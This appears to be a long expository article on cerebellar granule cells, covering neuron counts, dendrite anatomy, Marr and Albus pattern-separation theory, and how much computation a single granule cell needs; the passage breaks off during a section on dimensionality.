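# Cerebellar granule cells as simple computing units

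## What granule cells are and what a per-neuron multiplier measures

The cerebellum is a tightly folded structure at the back of the brain, below the cerebral hemispheres. Damage to it disrupts the smooth coordination of movement, though in humans most of it probably serves cognition. Its cortex has three layers: an outer *molecular layer* of axons and dendrites, a thin layer of large *Purkinje cells*, and an inner layer dense with *granule cells*. Granule cells are tiny excitatory neurons. (The hippocampus and the olfactory bulb have cells of the same name, which are a different matter.)

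Granule cells are the most numerous neurons in the brain. *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain* (Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2009) reports that the cerebellum makes up a tenth of the brain's mass but holds 80% of its neurons, nearly all of them granule cells. Each granule cell has only about four short dendrites and a handful of excitatory inputs, while many neurons elsewhere have thousands.

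David Marr in 1969 and James Albus in 1971 built a theory of the cerebellum on this contrast. In their account, a granule cell adds up its few inputs and fires when the sum passes a threshold. The granule cell layer turns a pattern of activity in comparatively few fibres into a pattern in very many cells. The theory also matters for estimates of the brain's computing power that count neurons and assign an amount of computation to each, because most of the neurons counted are granule cells.

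### The circuit

Signals enter the cerebellar cortex along *mossy fibres*, axons that come from the vestibular nuclei, the reticular formation, the spinal cord and, above all in humans, the pontine nuclei, which relay signals from the neocortex. Diedrichsen and McDougle (2026), in *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?*, estimate that about 40 million axons leave the human neocortex by this route, most of which send branches to the pontine nuclei. Mossy fibres carry signals to tens of billions of granule cells.

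A mossy fibre swells at intervals into large terminals. Each granule cell dendrite ends in a *claw*, a small tuft of fingers that wraps around one such terminal and forms synapses with it. Claws from many granule cells crowd around the same terminal, and a single mossy fibre contacts tens to hundreds of granule cells. The axons of inhibitory neurons called *Golgi cells* reach the same clusters. Both mossy fibres and granule cells excite Golgi cells, so inhibition increases with activity in the layer. This inhibition acts roughly like a higher threshold for a granule cell, so more of its inputs must be active together before it fires.

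The granule cell's axon rises to the molecular layer and splits into two branches that run in opposite directions, forming the *parallel fibre*. The fibre passes through the dendritic trees of many Purkinje cells, the only output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, and makes synapses with some of them. In *Non-allometric expansion and enhanced compartmentalization of Purkinje cell dendrites*, Busch and Hansel (2025) measured 6 to 7 centimetres of dendrite per human Purkinje cell. From that length and the density of *spines* (the small bumps that receive parallel fibre synapses), they extrapolate to between 500,000 and 1 million inputs per human cell, compared with 30,000 to 40,000 in the mouse. Multiplying spine density by length alone gives a lower figure of 400,000 to 600,000. Diedrichsen and McDougle use a round figure of one million.

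Each Purkinje cell also receives one *climbing fibre*, or sometimes two, from the inferior olive, a nucleus in the brainstem. A climbing fibre fires at most about three times a second, while the Purkinje cell fires 50 to 70 times a second even without special input. The climbing fibre's spikes change the strength of the parallel fibre synapses on that Purkinje cell. Eyeblink conditioning is the standard example. An animal hears a tone, and a fraction of a second later a puff of air strikes its eye. Mossy fibres carry the tone signal and set off a changing pattern of granule cell activity, while climbing fibres carry the puff signal. After many pairings, the granule cell pattern that usually precedes the puff comes to silence the Purkinje cell. Because Purkinje cells inhibit the cerebellar nuclei, this silence releases the nuclei from inhibition, and the eyelid closes in time for the puff.

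For this reason, researchers usually call the climbing fibre's message a *teaching signal*, though the name fits some tasks better than others. Diedrichsen and McDougle note that in experiments with rewards, climbing fibres often signal that an outcome was surprising but not whether it was good or bad, and a classical teaching signal would need to convey both. Granule cells have the same position in the circuit whether or not the name is accurate. Mossy fibres do not contact Purkinje cells directly, so a Purkinje cell can learn to respond only to distinctions that appear in the activity of its parallel fibres.

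### How many there are

Two ways of counting have given rather different answers. Azevedo and colleagues ground fixed brain tissue in a detergent solution until only loose nuclei remained, shook the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, stained the DNA and counted nuclei in small samples under a microscope. Multiplying the density of nuclei by the volume of liquid gives the number of cells. A second stain attaches to NeuN, a protein found in most neuronal nuclei but not in glial nuclei, and shows what share of the cells are neurons. This method, the *isotropic fractionator*, gave an average of 69.03 ± 6.65 billion neurons in the cerebellum across four men aged 50 to 71.

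The figure covers all cerebellar neurons that stain for NeuN, but granule cells outnumber the others so heavily that it would be nearly the same for granule cells alone. It excludes Purkinje cells, which lack NeuN, but there are only about 28 million of them.

In *stereology*, the older method, the investigator slices intact tissue, counts cells inside small sampling boxes of known volume, and multiplies the resulting density by the volume of the layer. Andersen and colleagues got 101 billion this way in 1992. Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014), in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, report that the same group's 2003 study of 19 men aged 19 to 84 gave 109 billion granule cells. Some counts in sections are lower. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, traces an estimate of 70 billion to work by Lange in 1975. Kiessling and colleagues (2014), in *Cerebellar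 granule cells are generated postnatally in humans*, found 37.6 billion per half of the cerebellum in infants of 10 to 11 months, or about 75 billion in total. Recent papers usually quote 50 to 70 billion for adults, and Diedrichsen and McDougle use the low end of that range.

The methods differ because each is prone to different errors. A count in sections depends on choosing representative slices, counting no cell twice, and using tissue that keeps its size. Brain tissue shrinks during preparation, so if the density comes from shrunken tissue and the volume from tissue that has not yet shrunk, their product is too large. A loss of 10% in each dimension would inflate the count by 37%, though this example only illustrates how sensitive the product is and is not evidence that Andersen's group made the mistake. The fractionator avoids slices, but grinding may break some nuclei, which then go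 uncounted, and the split into neurons and other cells is only as accurate as the stain. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*, a cell-counting paper from 2026, lists both weaknesses.

Azevedo's own data rule out the stain as the main cause of the difference. The cerebellum had 85 billion nuclei across all cell types, so the count would fall short of 101 billion even if every nucleus had belonged to a neuron. Age and sex also explain little of the difference. Both the 2003 and the 2009 brains were male, and Andersen's group found no overall loss of granule cells with age. *Do age and sex impact on the absolute cell numbers* (Oliveira-Pinto, Andrade-Moraes and colleagues, 2016) found stable numbers across adulthood and no difference between the sexes in 31 cerebella counted with the fractionator. The remaining explanations are nuclei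 lost in the fractionator count, sampling or shrinkage error in the stereological count, or differences between people. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* compared the methods directly in another part of the brain, and reports that stereology and two versions of the fractionator gave matching results in the visual cortex of one chimpanzee. This is evidence against a general flaw in either method, but it is weaker evidence about the granule cell layer, where cells are packed more densely than anywhere else in the brain.

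Four brains are also too few to estimate a population average precisely, as Goriely (2024) pointed out in *Eighty-six billion and counting*. For the whole brain, where Azevedo's figure is 86 billion neurons, Goriely calculated a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion. The interval is the mean plus or minus *t* times the standard deviation over the square root of the sample size, with *t* equal to 3.18 for four brains. The same formula gives an interval of about 58 to 80 billion for the cerebellum. Roberto Lent, one of the two senior scientists behind the 2009 count, defended the original estimate in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025) and stressed how hard it is to obtain and process human brains. Sixty-nine billion is the best single number for the cerebellum, but the true number could plausibly be 55 or 90 billion. This uncertainty is a modest problem for estimating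 computation, since even the extremes, 50 and 109 billion, differ by little more than a factor of two.

### Four short dendrites

The anatomy of single granule cells is much better known in rodents than in people. The most detailed recent figures come from Han, Meral and Lichtman (2026), in *Structured sampling of molecularly classified mossy fiber inputs by cerebellar granule cells*. They identified 364 granule cells in a stack of electron microscope images of one adult mouse's cerebellum. For 53 of these, every claw ended on a mossy fibre terminal that lay wholly inside the imaged block, so the list of inputs was complete. Those cells contacted 4.00 ± 0.65 terminals each, which means that three to five inputs is normal and ten would be extremely unusual.

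In the same reconstruction, the dendrites reached a mean straight-line distance of 17.62 ± 6.22 micrometres, measured from the centre of the cell body to the centre of the terminal, and the longest reached 40. This distance shows how far away a cell's partners are, but it differs slightly from the length of the dendrite itself. Four such dendrites add up to perhaps 70 micrometres, whereas a mouse Purkinje cell has about 6,000 micrometres of dendrite. Delvendahl, Straub and Hallermann (2015) report in *Dendritic patch-clamp recordings from cerebellar granule cells demonstrate electrotonic compactness* that the dendrites are thin, about 0.7 micrometres across, and that granule cells in mice have four on average.

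The sample of 53 cells is biased toward short dendrites, because a cell with a long dendrite is more likely to have a claw outside the block and so be excluded. Han and colleagues acknowledge this bias but consider the sample representative because its distances agree with earlier measurements. Cells with many dendrites would also be excluded more often than cells with few, so the true average could be a little above four dendrites per cell. That would still fit the usual range of four to five mossy fibres per cell.

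Writers on the human cerebellum generally assume that these numbers carry over to humans, but comparable measurements of human granule cells are scarce. Purkinje cells give a reason for caution, because Busch and Hansel found that the human cell differs from the mouse's in shape as well as size. Its dendrites are about eleven times as long in total and spread sideways into several separate compartments. *Human Purkinje cells outperform mouse Purkinje cells in dendritic complexity*, published in 2024, describes the first electrical recordings of human Purkinje cells, in slices of living tissue left over from surgery. No comparable anatomical evidence suggests that human granule cells have dozens of dendrites, but the figure of four dendrites for humans is largely an inference from other mammals.

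### The multiplier and its two baselines

A *point neuron* is about the simplest useful model of a nerve cell. It has *n* inputs, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, each with a weight *w*, and a threshold θ. At each time step it fires if

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ > θ

and stays silent otherwise. The model has no shape: all inputs meet at one place, and it does not matter which dendrite they came in on. The cost of running it is roughly proportional to *n*, since each input needs one multiplication and one addition, and the comparison with the threshold adds a single operation at the end.

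The *per-neuron multiplier*, *m*, is the number of operations needed to reproduce a real neuron's input-output behaviour, divided by the number needed to simulate a point neuron with the same inputs. If a granule cell's firing follows from the weighted sum of its four inputs, *m* is close to 1. If an adequate model needs ten times as many operations as the point neuron, perhaps because it must keep track of what each synapse did over the last half second, *m* is 10.

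The multiplier depends on what counts as an adequate model. A model that has to place each spike to within a millisecond needs more computation than one that only has to get the average firing rate right, and a model that includes changes in synaptic strength needs more than one with fixed weights. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the granule cell and still report different multipliers, because they want the model to reproduce different behaviour.

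Per-neuron multipliers can also differ because they use different baselines. The definition above compares a granule cell with a point neuron that has the same four inputs, but estimates of the whole brain's computing power often start from an "average" neuron. *Scale of the Human Brain*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives around 1,000 synapses for that average neuron and a handful for a granule cell. The page's totals of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and about 10¹¹ neurons work out at 1,800 to 3,200 synapses per neuron. Few neurons are close to this average. Neocortical neurons have about 7,000 synapses each, and the huge number of granule cells pulls the mean down.

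Converting from one baseline to the other takes one line. If the average neuron is itself a point neuron with *N* inputs and both models run at the same time step, the relative cost of a granule cell is

*m* × 4 / *N*

With *m* = 1 and *N* = 1,000, the ratio is 0.004, so 250 granule cells take as much computation as one average neuron. With *m* = 10, it is 0.04. "Ten times a point neuron" and "one twenty-fifth of an average neuron" can therefore describe the same cell, and a reader who doesn't know which baseline is being used can easily be wrong by a factor of several hundred. A granule cell would need a multiplier of 250 to take as much computation as the average neuron, or 450 to 800 on the higher synapse counts.

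The two ratios also rest on different kinds of evidence. The ratio near one, against a four-input point neuron, is a claim about what happens inside the cell, and recordings or detailed models could refute it. The ratio far below one, against an average neuron, follows mostly from counting inputs, and would hold even if researchers discovered many more mechanisms inside the cell. For the granule cell, both ratios count only its inputs. The synapses that its parallel fibre makes are inputs to Purkinje cells, so a neuron-by-neuron tally counts them there. With 28 million Purkinje cells receiving 500,000 to 1 million inputs each, there are 14 to 28 trillion of these synapses, or a few hundred for every granule cell.

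Researchers disagree about what happens inside the cell. In the view that began with Marr and Albus, a granule cell is a simple threshold unit, and the layer's computing power comes from the number of cells and the variety of their input combinations. If so, the per-neuron multiplier is near 1.

Others hold that the cell also processes timing and learns. Its synapses respond differently to the first spike in a burst than to later ones, granule cells differ in how their responses change over time, and the strength of mossy fibre synapses can change with experience. The threshold rule above keeps no information from one time step to the next, so a model that included these effects would need extra variables to do so, and the multiplier would rise above 1.

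A more radical doubt is whether the granule cell layer as a whole fits the classical theory, which predicts that few granule cells are active at once and that their activity varies in many independent ways. Diedrichsen and McDougle cite an early test with negative findings, and newer recordings that do show this sparse, high-dimensional code. If the activity turned out not to fit the theory at all, the theory would no longer be a reason to think a single cell is simple, and the multiplier would have to rest on measurements of the cell alone. The multiplier could even be lower. Where many granule cells carry nearly the same signal, a simulation could replace a group of them with one unit, which would take less computation per cell than a point neuron with four inputs.

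## Marr and Albus: each granule cell as a detector of a combination of inputs

David Marr developed his theory as a research student in Cambridge, starting from the anatomy of the cat's cerebellum that John Eccles, Masao Ito and János Szentágothai had compiled in a 1967 book. In *A Theory of Cerebellar Cortex* (1969), Marr proposed that the cerebellum learns motor skills by association. In his theory, each Purkinje cell controls one small piece of movement and learns the *contexts* in which that piece should occur. Mossy fibres carry the context, such as the current positions of the limbs. During practice, the cerebral cortex directs the movement, and each Purkinje cell's climbing fibre fires whenever that cell's piece of movement is due. After enough practice, the context alone drives the Purkinje cell.

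But contexts often resemble each other. Two reaches that end a few centimetres apart may begin with nearly the same mossy fibre activity, and a Purkinje cell that received mossy fibre input directly would tend to respond the same way to both. In Marr's theory, granule cells solve this problem by *pattern separation*, which turns two overlapping sets of active mossy fibres into two sets of active parallel fibres that overlap much less.

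### Codons

Marr used the word *codon* for a subset of the mossy fibres that are active at a given moment. The name comes from the nucleotide triplets of the genetic code, according to *Expansion coding and computation in the cerebellum* (Sanger, Yamashita and Kawato, 2020). A granule cell with a threshold of four fires only when at least four of its mossy fibres are active together. If it has exactly four inputs, it fires only when one particular codon of size four occurs.

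A set of 100 mossy fibres contains 3,921,225 possible codons of four fibres each. Marr estimated that 200,000 granule cells contact one Purkinje cell, so 100 fibres could supply about twenty different codons for each of those granule cells.

The reduction in overlap follows from counting. Suppose that two mossy fibre patterns each have *L* active fibres, and that *W* of these are common to both. Each pattern contains as many codons of size *R* as there are ways to choose *R* fibres from *L*. The two patterns share as many codons as there are ways to choose *R* fibres from *W*. The shared fraction is therefore

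*W*(*W* − 1)…(*W* − *R* + 1) / *L*(*L* − 1)…(*L* − *R* + 1)

which approaches (*W*/*L*)ᴿ when the numbers are large.

If granule cells need all four of their inputs to be active, two patterns that share half their active fibres share only about 6% of their active granule cells. For example, two patterns of 100 active fibres with 50 in common each contain 3,921,225 groups of four fibres, of which 230,300, or 5.9%, lie wholly within the shared fibres. This proportion approaches 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, as the number of active fibres grows.

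Granule cells separate very similar patterns less effectively. If two inputs share 90% of their active fibres, they still share about 66% of their groups of four active fibres. Marr noted that no granule cell has more than seven claws, which limits how finely the cerebellum can discriminate. Beyond that limit, he thought, control must return to the cerebrum.

The threshold matters as much as the number of cells. Suppose that each mossy fibre is active with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A granule cell that needs three of its four inputs then fires with probability

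4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ = 0.0037

where the first term covers the four ways in which exactly three inputs can be active, and the second covers the case in which all four are. The table gives the result for each possible threshold. The last column shows how far two granule cell patterns overlap when the mossy fibre patterns behind them share half of their active fibres.

| Active inputs needed, out of four | Granule cells active | Active granule cells shared by the two patterns |
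|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 61% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 32% |
| 3 | 0.37% | 15% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 6% |

With a threshold of one, recoding raises a 50% overlap between patterns to 61%. Granule cells separate patterns because each cell requires several inputs to coincide, and a large layer of cells would not be enough without this requirement.

### A threshold that follows the input

A drawback of a high threshold is that it can leave almost no cells active. In the last row of the table, an input would excite only about 20 of the 200,000 granule cells that contact a Purkinje cell. The best threshold therefore depends on how many mossy fibres are active, and Marr expected that number to range from about 20 to about 2,000.

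Marr first estimated how many mossy fibres can influence one Purkinje cell. He took an average of 4.5 claws per granule cell, which gives 900,000 claws. Mossy fibre terminals occur in clumps of seven or eight, and each terminal meets about 20 granule cell dendrites, so a single fibre reaches the same Purkinje cell by about 150 routes. Dividing 900,000 by 150 gives 6,000 fibres, which Marr raised to 7,000 to allow for fibres at the edges.

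Marr then calculated how many granule cells would fire if half of them had four claws, half had five, and the wiring were random. With 300 active mossy fibres, 2,929 granule cells would fire at a threshold of two, but only 109 at a threshold of three. With 700 active fibres, the numbers would be 15,979 and 1,395. With 1,300 active fibres, 8,950 would fire at a threshold of three and 711 at a threshold of four. He wanted the highest threshold that still left at least 500 granule cells active, because the Purkinje cell could not respond reliably to smaller samples. The threshold should therefore be two for 300 active fibres, three for 700 and four for 1,300.

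Marr proposed that Golgi cells make this adjustment. A Golgi cell's lower dendrites receive mossy fibre input, and its upper dendrites receive parallel fibre input. The lower dendrites let the cell set an initial threshold quickly. The signal from the upper dendrites arrives after the granule cells have responded, and raises the threshold if too many of them are active. By Marr's estimate, one Golgi cell inhibits about 4,500 granule cells, so they all share a single threshold.

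Across the range of inputs Marr considered, this scheme keeps between 500 and 9,000 granule cells active per Purkinje cell, or 0.25% to 4.5% of them. He called the model crude and believed its assumption of random wiring was false, because mossy fibres that are active together probably end near one another. He used the assumption because it made calculation possible and he expected a real cerebellum to store at least as much as a randomly wired one.

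### How many patterns a Purkinje cell can store

Low activity is useful at the next stage. Marr simplified each synapse between a parallel fibre and a Purkinje cell to a switch that starts with no effect and changes to full strength if the parallel fibre and the climbing fibre are active at about the same time. Once a Purkinje cell has learned a pattern, every parallel fibre in that pattern has a strengthened synapse. The cell should then fire only when nearly all of the active parallel fibres have strengthened synapses. *Basket* and *stellate* cells, inhibitory neurons of the molecular layer, impose this condition by inhibiting the Purkinje cell in proportion to the total parallel fibre activity.

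Storage fails when too many synapses have changed, because an unfamiliar pattern will then activate mostly strengthened synapses by chance. Marr set the safe limit at 70% of synapses. If each learned pattern uses *n* of the 200,000 parallel fibres, chosen at random, the probability that a given synapse is still unchanged after *x* patterns is (1 − *n*/200,000)ˣ. The capacity is the largest *x* for which this probability stays above 0.3. This gives 480 patterns when each uses 500 parallel fibres, 240 when each uses 1,000, 47 when each uses 5,000 and 11 when each uses 20,000. Marr concluded that an average Purkinje cell could probably store more than 200 patterns.

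Marr could not simulate a system of this size in 1969. Tyrrell and Willshaw (1992), in *Cerebellar Cortex*, built a full-scale model of one Purkinje cell with its 200,000 granule cells, 13,000 mossy fibres, and supporting Golgi, basket and stellate cells. They had to change parts of Marr's design, and found that some of his assumptions conflict with the anatomy. His estimate of 200 stored patterns was still of the right order of magnitude, but the system stored less and behaved more randomly than he had expected. The simulation shows that very simple granule cells are good enough for the task, though real ones may be more complex.

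### Albus and the perceptron

James Albus, who worked on cybernetics at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, independently reached a similar theory. He started from the *perceptron*, a learning device that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in 1958. In a perceptron, a layer of *association cells* receives the input and passes its activity through adjustable weights to a *response cell*, which fires if the weighted sum exceeds a threshold. The training rule changes the weights only when the response cell makes an error. It lowers the weights from all the active association cells if the response cell fired when it should not have, and raises them if it failed to fire when it should have.

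Albus (1971), in *A Theory of Cerebellar Function*, identified the granule cells with the association cells of a perceptron and the Purkinje cell with its response cell. He considered a simple perceptron hopelessly inadequate for patterns as complex as those in the nervous system. One remedy is a *binary decoder*, which has a separate association cell for every possible input pattern. The response cell can then learn any classification. But *N* inputs require 2ᴺ association cells, which is about a million for 20 inputs and about 10³⁰ for 100. A decoder also cannot generalise, because what the response cell learns about one pattern does not affect its response to a similar one.

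Albus proposed a compromise that he called *expansion recoding*. The *N* inputs lead to 100*N* association cells, of which no more than 1% are active at a time. He argued that this restriction loses no information. There are 2ᴺ possible input patterns and more than 100ᴺ ways to choose *N* active cells from 100*N*. That leaves at least 50ᴺ codes for every input pattern, so if codes are assigned close to randomly, even similar inputs will usually receive very different codes.

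This calculation counts all possible codes, including ones that real granule cells cannot produce. A cell with four inputs can respond only to combinations of those four, and similar mossy fibre patterns will still excite some of the same cells, as Marr's overlap formula shows. Albus acknowledged that the gain under realistic conditions was hard to determine. In his small computer simulation, 20 mossy fibres excited 2,000 granule cells, with Golgi cells holding activity to about 1%. Two very similar mossy fibre patterns produced granule cell patterns that were alike in some respects but easy to tell apart.

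Albus wanted low activity mainly because it speeds up learning. If each association cell is active for only 1% of patterns, its weight rarely needs to change, and an adjustment for one pattern seldom disturbs what the response cell has learned about another. Marr had argued from storage capacity instead, but both arguments are based on the interference between patterns that use the same synapses.

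Albus also gave the Golgi cells a somewhat different job. Marr's Golgi cells allow parallel fibre activity to vary within limits, whereas Albus treated them as an automatic gain control that holds it nearly constant. Let *M* be the mossy fibre firing rate and *P* the parallel fibre rate. Let *a* be the gain of the granule cells, *b* the gain of the Golgi cells, and *K* the strength of the mossy fibre input to Golgi cells relative to their parallel fibre input. In his model,

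d*P*/d*M* = *a*(1 − *Kb*) / (1 + *ab*)

Albus assumed rough values of 100 for both gains. Without Golgi cells (*b* = 0), each extra mossy fibre spike would add 100 parallel fibre spikes. With feedback from the parallel fibres alone (*K* = 0), each extra spike would add about 0.01. If *K* were 0.01, it would add none, and the input would still determine which cells are active but not the total activity.

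### A distinction that a weighted sum cannot learn

The value of the extra layer is easiest to see with *exclusive-or*, where the response cell should fire when exactly one of two inputs is active. No weighted sum of the two inputs can do this, so training the weights cannot help. To fire for either input alone, the cell needs both weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, to be greater than its threshold θ. To stay silent when neither input is active, it needs θ to be zero or more. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is also greater than θ, so the cell fires when both inputs are active.

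Albus's example recodes the four cases onto five association cells:

| Input | Association cells | Should the response cell fire? |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 10000 | No |
| 01 | 00100 | Yes |
| 10 | 01001 | Yes |
| 11 | 00010 | No |

Each association cell is active in at most one case. Positive weights from the second and third cells and zero weights from the others solve the problem. Training needs at most one adjustment per pattern.

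These codes are schematic, since one of the cells fires when no input is active. Three threshold units that are more like granule cells are also enough. The first fires for input one, the second for input two, and the third only when both are active, which makes it a codon detector. With weights of 1, 1 and −2, their weighted sum is 0 when neither input is active, 1 when only one is, and 0 when both are, so any threshold between 0 and 1 gives the right answer.

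This solution needs a negative weight, but granule cells only excite. In Albus's theory, basket and stellate cells provide the negative weights, because parallel fibres excite them and they inhibit Purkinje cells. An adjustable granule cell threshold could instead avoid the need for a negative weight. If Golgi cells raise the threshold from one to two when both inputs are active, the first two granule cells do not fire and only the third does. The Purkinje cell can then solve the problem with positive weights from the first two and a zero weight from the third.

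### Which way the Purkinje synapses change

Marr and Albus disagreed about how the climbing fibre affects the synapses between parallel fibres and the Purkinje cell. Marr proposed that joint activity in a climbing fibre and a parallel fibre strengthens the parallel fibre's synapse, so that the Purkinje cell learns to fire, whereas Albus proposed that it weakens the synapse, so that the cell learns to pause.

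Albus used physiological evidence to support his view that learning weakens synapses. A burst in the climbing fibre makes a Purkinje cell pause for 15 to 30 milliseconds, and to learn the same pause, the cell must receive less excitation. He also argued that strengthening would be unstable. A stronger synapse makes the cell fire more, and if joint firing strengthens the synapse, the next increase is larger. A synapse trained twice as much as another would be twice as strong for a while, but with continued practice both would reach their maximum strength and the difference would disappear. Weakening avoids this problem because the corrections shrink as the errors do, which fits the common experience that long practice refines a skill.

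Experiments have supported Albus's view that parallel fibre synapses weaken. Brunel, Hakim and Nadal (2025), in *From the perceptron to the cerebellum*, trace the evidence to work by Ito's group in the early 1980s and cite later support from recordings in animals during simple learning tasks. Albus (1989), in *Marr and Albus Theories of the Cerebellum*, also reported that experiments had confirmed the weakening. These synapses also strengthen, but Sanger and colleagues note that this happens when parallel fibres are active without the climbing fibre, the opposite of Marr's rule.

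Marr had written that his theory would collapse if this prediction failed. His account of the Purkinje cell was wrong on this point, but his account of the granule cell still holds, because the overlap calculation does not depend on whether learning strengthens or weakens the synapses at the next stage.

Albus estimated that each Purkinje cell could classify about 200,000 patterns, compared with Marr's estimate of 200. Albus relied on a theorem that a perceptron can learn about twice as many two-way classifications as it has adjustable weights, provided that the weights can be positive or negative. The two figures measure somewhat different things, because Marr counted patterns that a cell could pick out from unfamiliar ones using synapses that change once and in one direction, while Albus counted patterns that a cell could sort into two classes using finely graded weights. Albus's figure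 is also optimistic, because each basket cell inhibits about 50 Purkinje cells, so an adjustment made for one will disturb the others.

A later finding supports the general idea that a Purkinje cell acts as a perceptron. As Brunel and colleagues recount, anatomy suggested that a granule cell should contact about half of the Purkinje cells its parallel fibre passes, but recordings in rat slices found a detectable response in only about 10% of pairs. About 80% of the synapses therefore seem to be silent. The same researchers had calculated that a perceptron with no negative weights, when filled to capacity, has half its weights at exactly zero, and more than half if it must tolerate noise. Because they chose the noise tolerance to fit the data, the match supports the idea but does not test it independently.

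### What the theory requires of a single granule cell

To detect a combination of inputs, a granule cell needs only a sum, a threshold and fixed input weights. Marr's calculations give every input the same weight, so the cell just has to count how many are active, which is even simpler than what a general point neuron computes. The threshold varies, but one Golgi cell sets it for thousands of granule cells, so this adds little computation per granule cell and the multiplier stays close to 1.

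All the learning takes place at the synapses on Purkinje cells and, in Albus's version, also at those on basket and stellate cells. This is plausible because Purkinje cells have so many synapses. In *50 years since the Marr, Ito, and Albus models of the cerebellum*, Kawato, Ohmae and colleagues (2020) estimate that humans have 10 trillion parallel fibre synapses on Purkinje cells and 200 billion mossy fibre synapses on granule cells. If storage capacity grows with the number of adjustable synapses, changes at the granule cell could add only about 2%.

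Marr had a different argument for fixed input weights. Each granule cell contacts at least 300 Purkinje cells, and each of those learns about 200 patterns. He calculated that almost every mossy fibre synapse would play a part in at least one of these patterns. If learning could strengthen these synapses, it would eventually strengthen practically all of them, as if they had been strong from the start. This argument is convincing for synapses that change once and permanently, but it does not apply to synapses that can both strengthen and weaken, or that adapt to the statistics of their inputs regardless of what the Purkinje cells are learning.

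Marr thought that evidence against fixed weights would be "embarrassing but not catastrophic". The theory of recoding could therefore be right even if granule cells have adjustable synapses and a multiplier above 1.

Timing is also an issue for both theories, because in them the Purkinje cell's response depends only on the mossy fibre activity at that moment. Brunel and colleagues call this a major drawback, since in eyeblink conditioning the animal must respond at a set delay after a signal that may already have ended. Something between the mossy fibre and the Purkinje cell's output has to produce this delay, and the granule cell is one candidate among several.

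A third simplification, that cells are either on or off, is less of a problem. Muscle control needs graded commands, and some granule cells may signal with their firing rate. But Kawato and colleagues note that a weighted sum of enough non-linear units can approximate any smooth function, so a large and varied granule cell layer would help with graded control too. Each unit can still be simple, as long as it responds non-linearly and differently from its neighbours.

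### Predictions

Marr and Albus both ended their papers with predictions, and later reviewers have inferred others. The predictions about the granule cell layer and its output are as follows.

- **Few granule cells are active at once.** Marr predicted less than one in twenty within any period of about 50 milliseconds. Albus predicted 1% or less, at a nearly constant level.
- **Neighbouring parallel fibres do not fire together.** Albus expected scattered, apparently random activity in an animal that is awake and moving.
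- **Similar inputs produce less similar granule cell patterns.** This is pattern separation itself, and Sanger and colleagues list it among the original predictions.
- **A granule cell responds non-linearly.** One active mossy fibre should usually have little effect, while several together should make the cell fire.
- **Granule cells combine different kinds of signal.** Kawato and colleagues include this prediction, at least for some regions and functions. A cell whose four inputs all carried the same message would detect no useful combination.
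- **The recoding does not change with experience.** The same mossy fibre pattern should always excite the same granule cells, which requires fixed synapses in Marr's account.
- **Golgi cells regulate the amount of activity.** Marr added that a Golgi cell should follow whichever of its two sets of dendrites receives the stronger input, and not the sum of the two.
- **Climbing fibres control changes at parallel fibre synapses.** Marr predicted strengthening and Albus predicted weakening.

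Marr's theory needs granule cells to sample varied combinations of inputs, and wiring diagrams can test whether they do. Marr assumed purely random wiring only for convenience, so the theory does not depend on it.

There is evidence against several of these predictions, including reports of dense activity and of plasticity at mossy fibre synapses. Sanger and colleagues reply that the core of the theory is the expansion into a large set of varied responses, and that low activity, low overlap and unchanging responses were never essential. This defence makes the theory harder to refute, but it weakens the case that granule cells are simple, since elaborate cells could also supply such a set.

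## Why about four inputs per cell may be enough

Billings, Piasini and colleagues (2014), in *Network Structure within the Cerebellar Input Layer Enables Lossless Sparse Encoding*, point out that granule cells have kept their few dendrites in fish, amphibians, reptiles and mammals. This suggests that extra dendrites have some disadvantage, because more inputs seem better under Marr's overlap formula. For two mossy fibre patterns that share half of their active fibres, the formula gives a granule cell overlap of about 6% if each cell needs all of its four inputs to be active, but only 0.1% if each needs all of ten.

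Later models suggest that, with more inputs, granule cells can fire too rarely to pass on the information in the mossy fibres, and that their responses become similar.

### Counting the directions in which activity varies

The activity of *M* cells at one moment is a point in a space with *M* axes, one per cell. Over many moments the points form a cloud. If the cells vary independently, the cloud spreads in every direction, and if they all rise and fall together, it lies along a single line. The cells' *covariance matrix* records how much each cell varies and how much each pair varies together. Its *eigenvalues*, λ₁ to λ_M, are the variances of the cloud along its own main axes. The usual measure of *dimensionality*, which Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning*, also use, is

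*d* = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_M)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_M²)

If all the eigenvalues are equal, *d* is *M*. If only one of them differs from zero, *d* is 1.

If two cells each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is ρ, their covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ, so their dimensionality is *d* = 2/(1 + ρ²). This is 2 when the cells are independent, 1.6 when their correlation is 0.5, and 1 when they are identical.

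A three-cell example shows how a threshold can raise dimensionality. Two independent mossy fibres are each active half of the time, and two granule cells copy one fibre each, which gives a dimensionality of 2. If a third cell adds the two fibres, the eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and the dimensionality falls to 1.6 because the third cell repeats what the other two carry. If the third cell instead fires only when both fibres are active, the eigenvalues are about 0.40, 0.25 and 0.04, and the dimensionality rises to 2.12. This third cell is the same coincidence detector that made exclusive-or solvable. The gain is small because the detector is still correlated with the two cells that copy its inputs.

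In a large layer, even slight correlations matter. If all *M* cells have the same variance, the formula becomes

*d* = *M* / (1 + (*M* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the average squared correlation between pairs of cells. With a correlation of 0.02 between every pair, 500 cells have a dimensionality of about 417. With a correlation of 0.1 they have only 83, and no number of additional cells with the same correlation could bring it above 100.

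### Information against sparseness

Billings and colleagues measured the granule cell layer of the rat and found 1.9 million granule cells and 660,000 mossy fibre terminals per cubic millimetre, or 2.9 granule cells per terminal. They then modelled a ball of tissue 80 micrometres across, about the thickness of the layer in rodents. It held 176 terminals and 509 granule cells.

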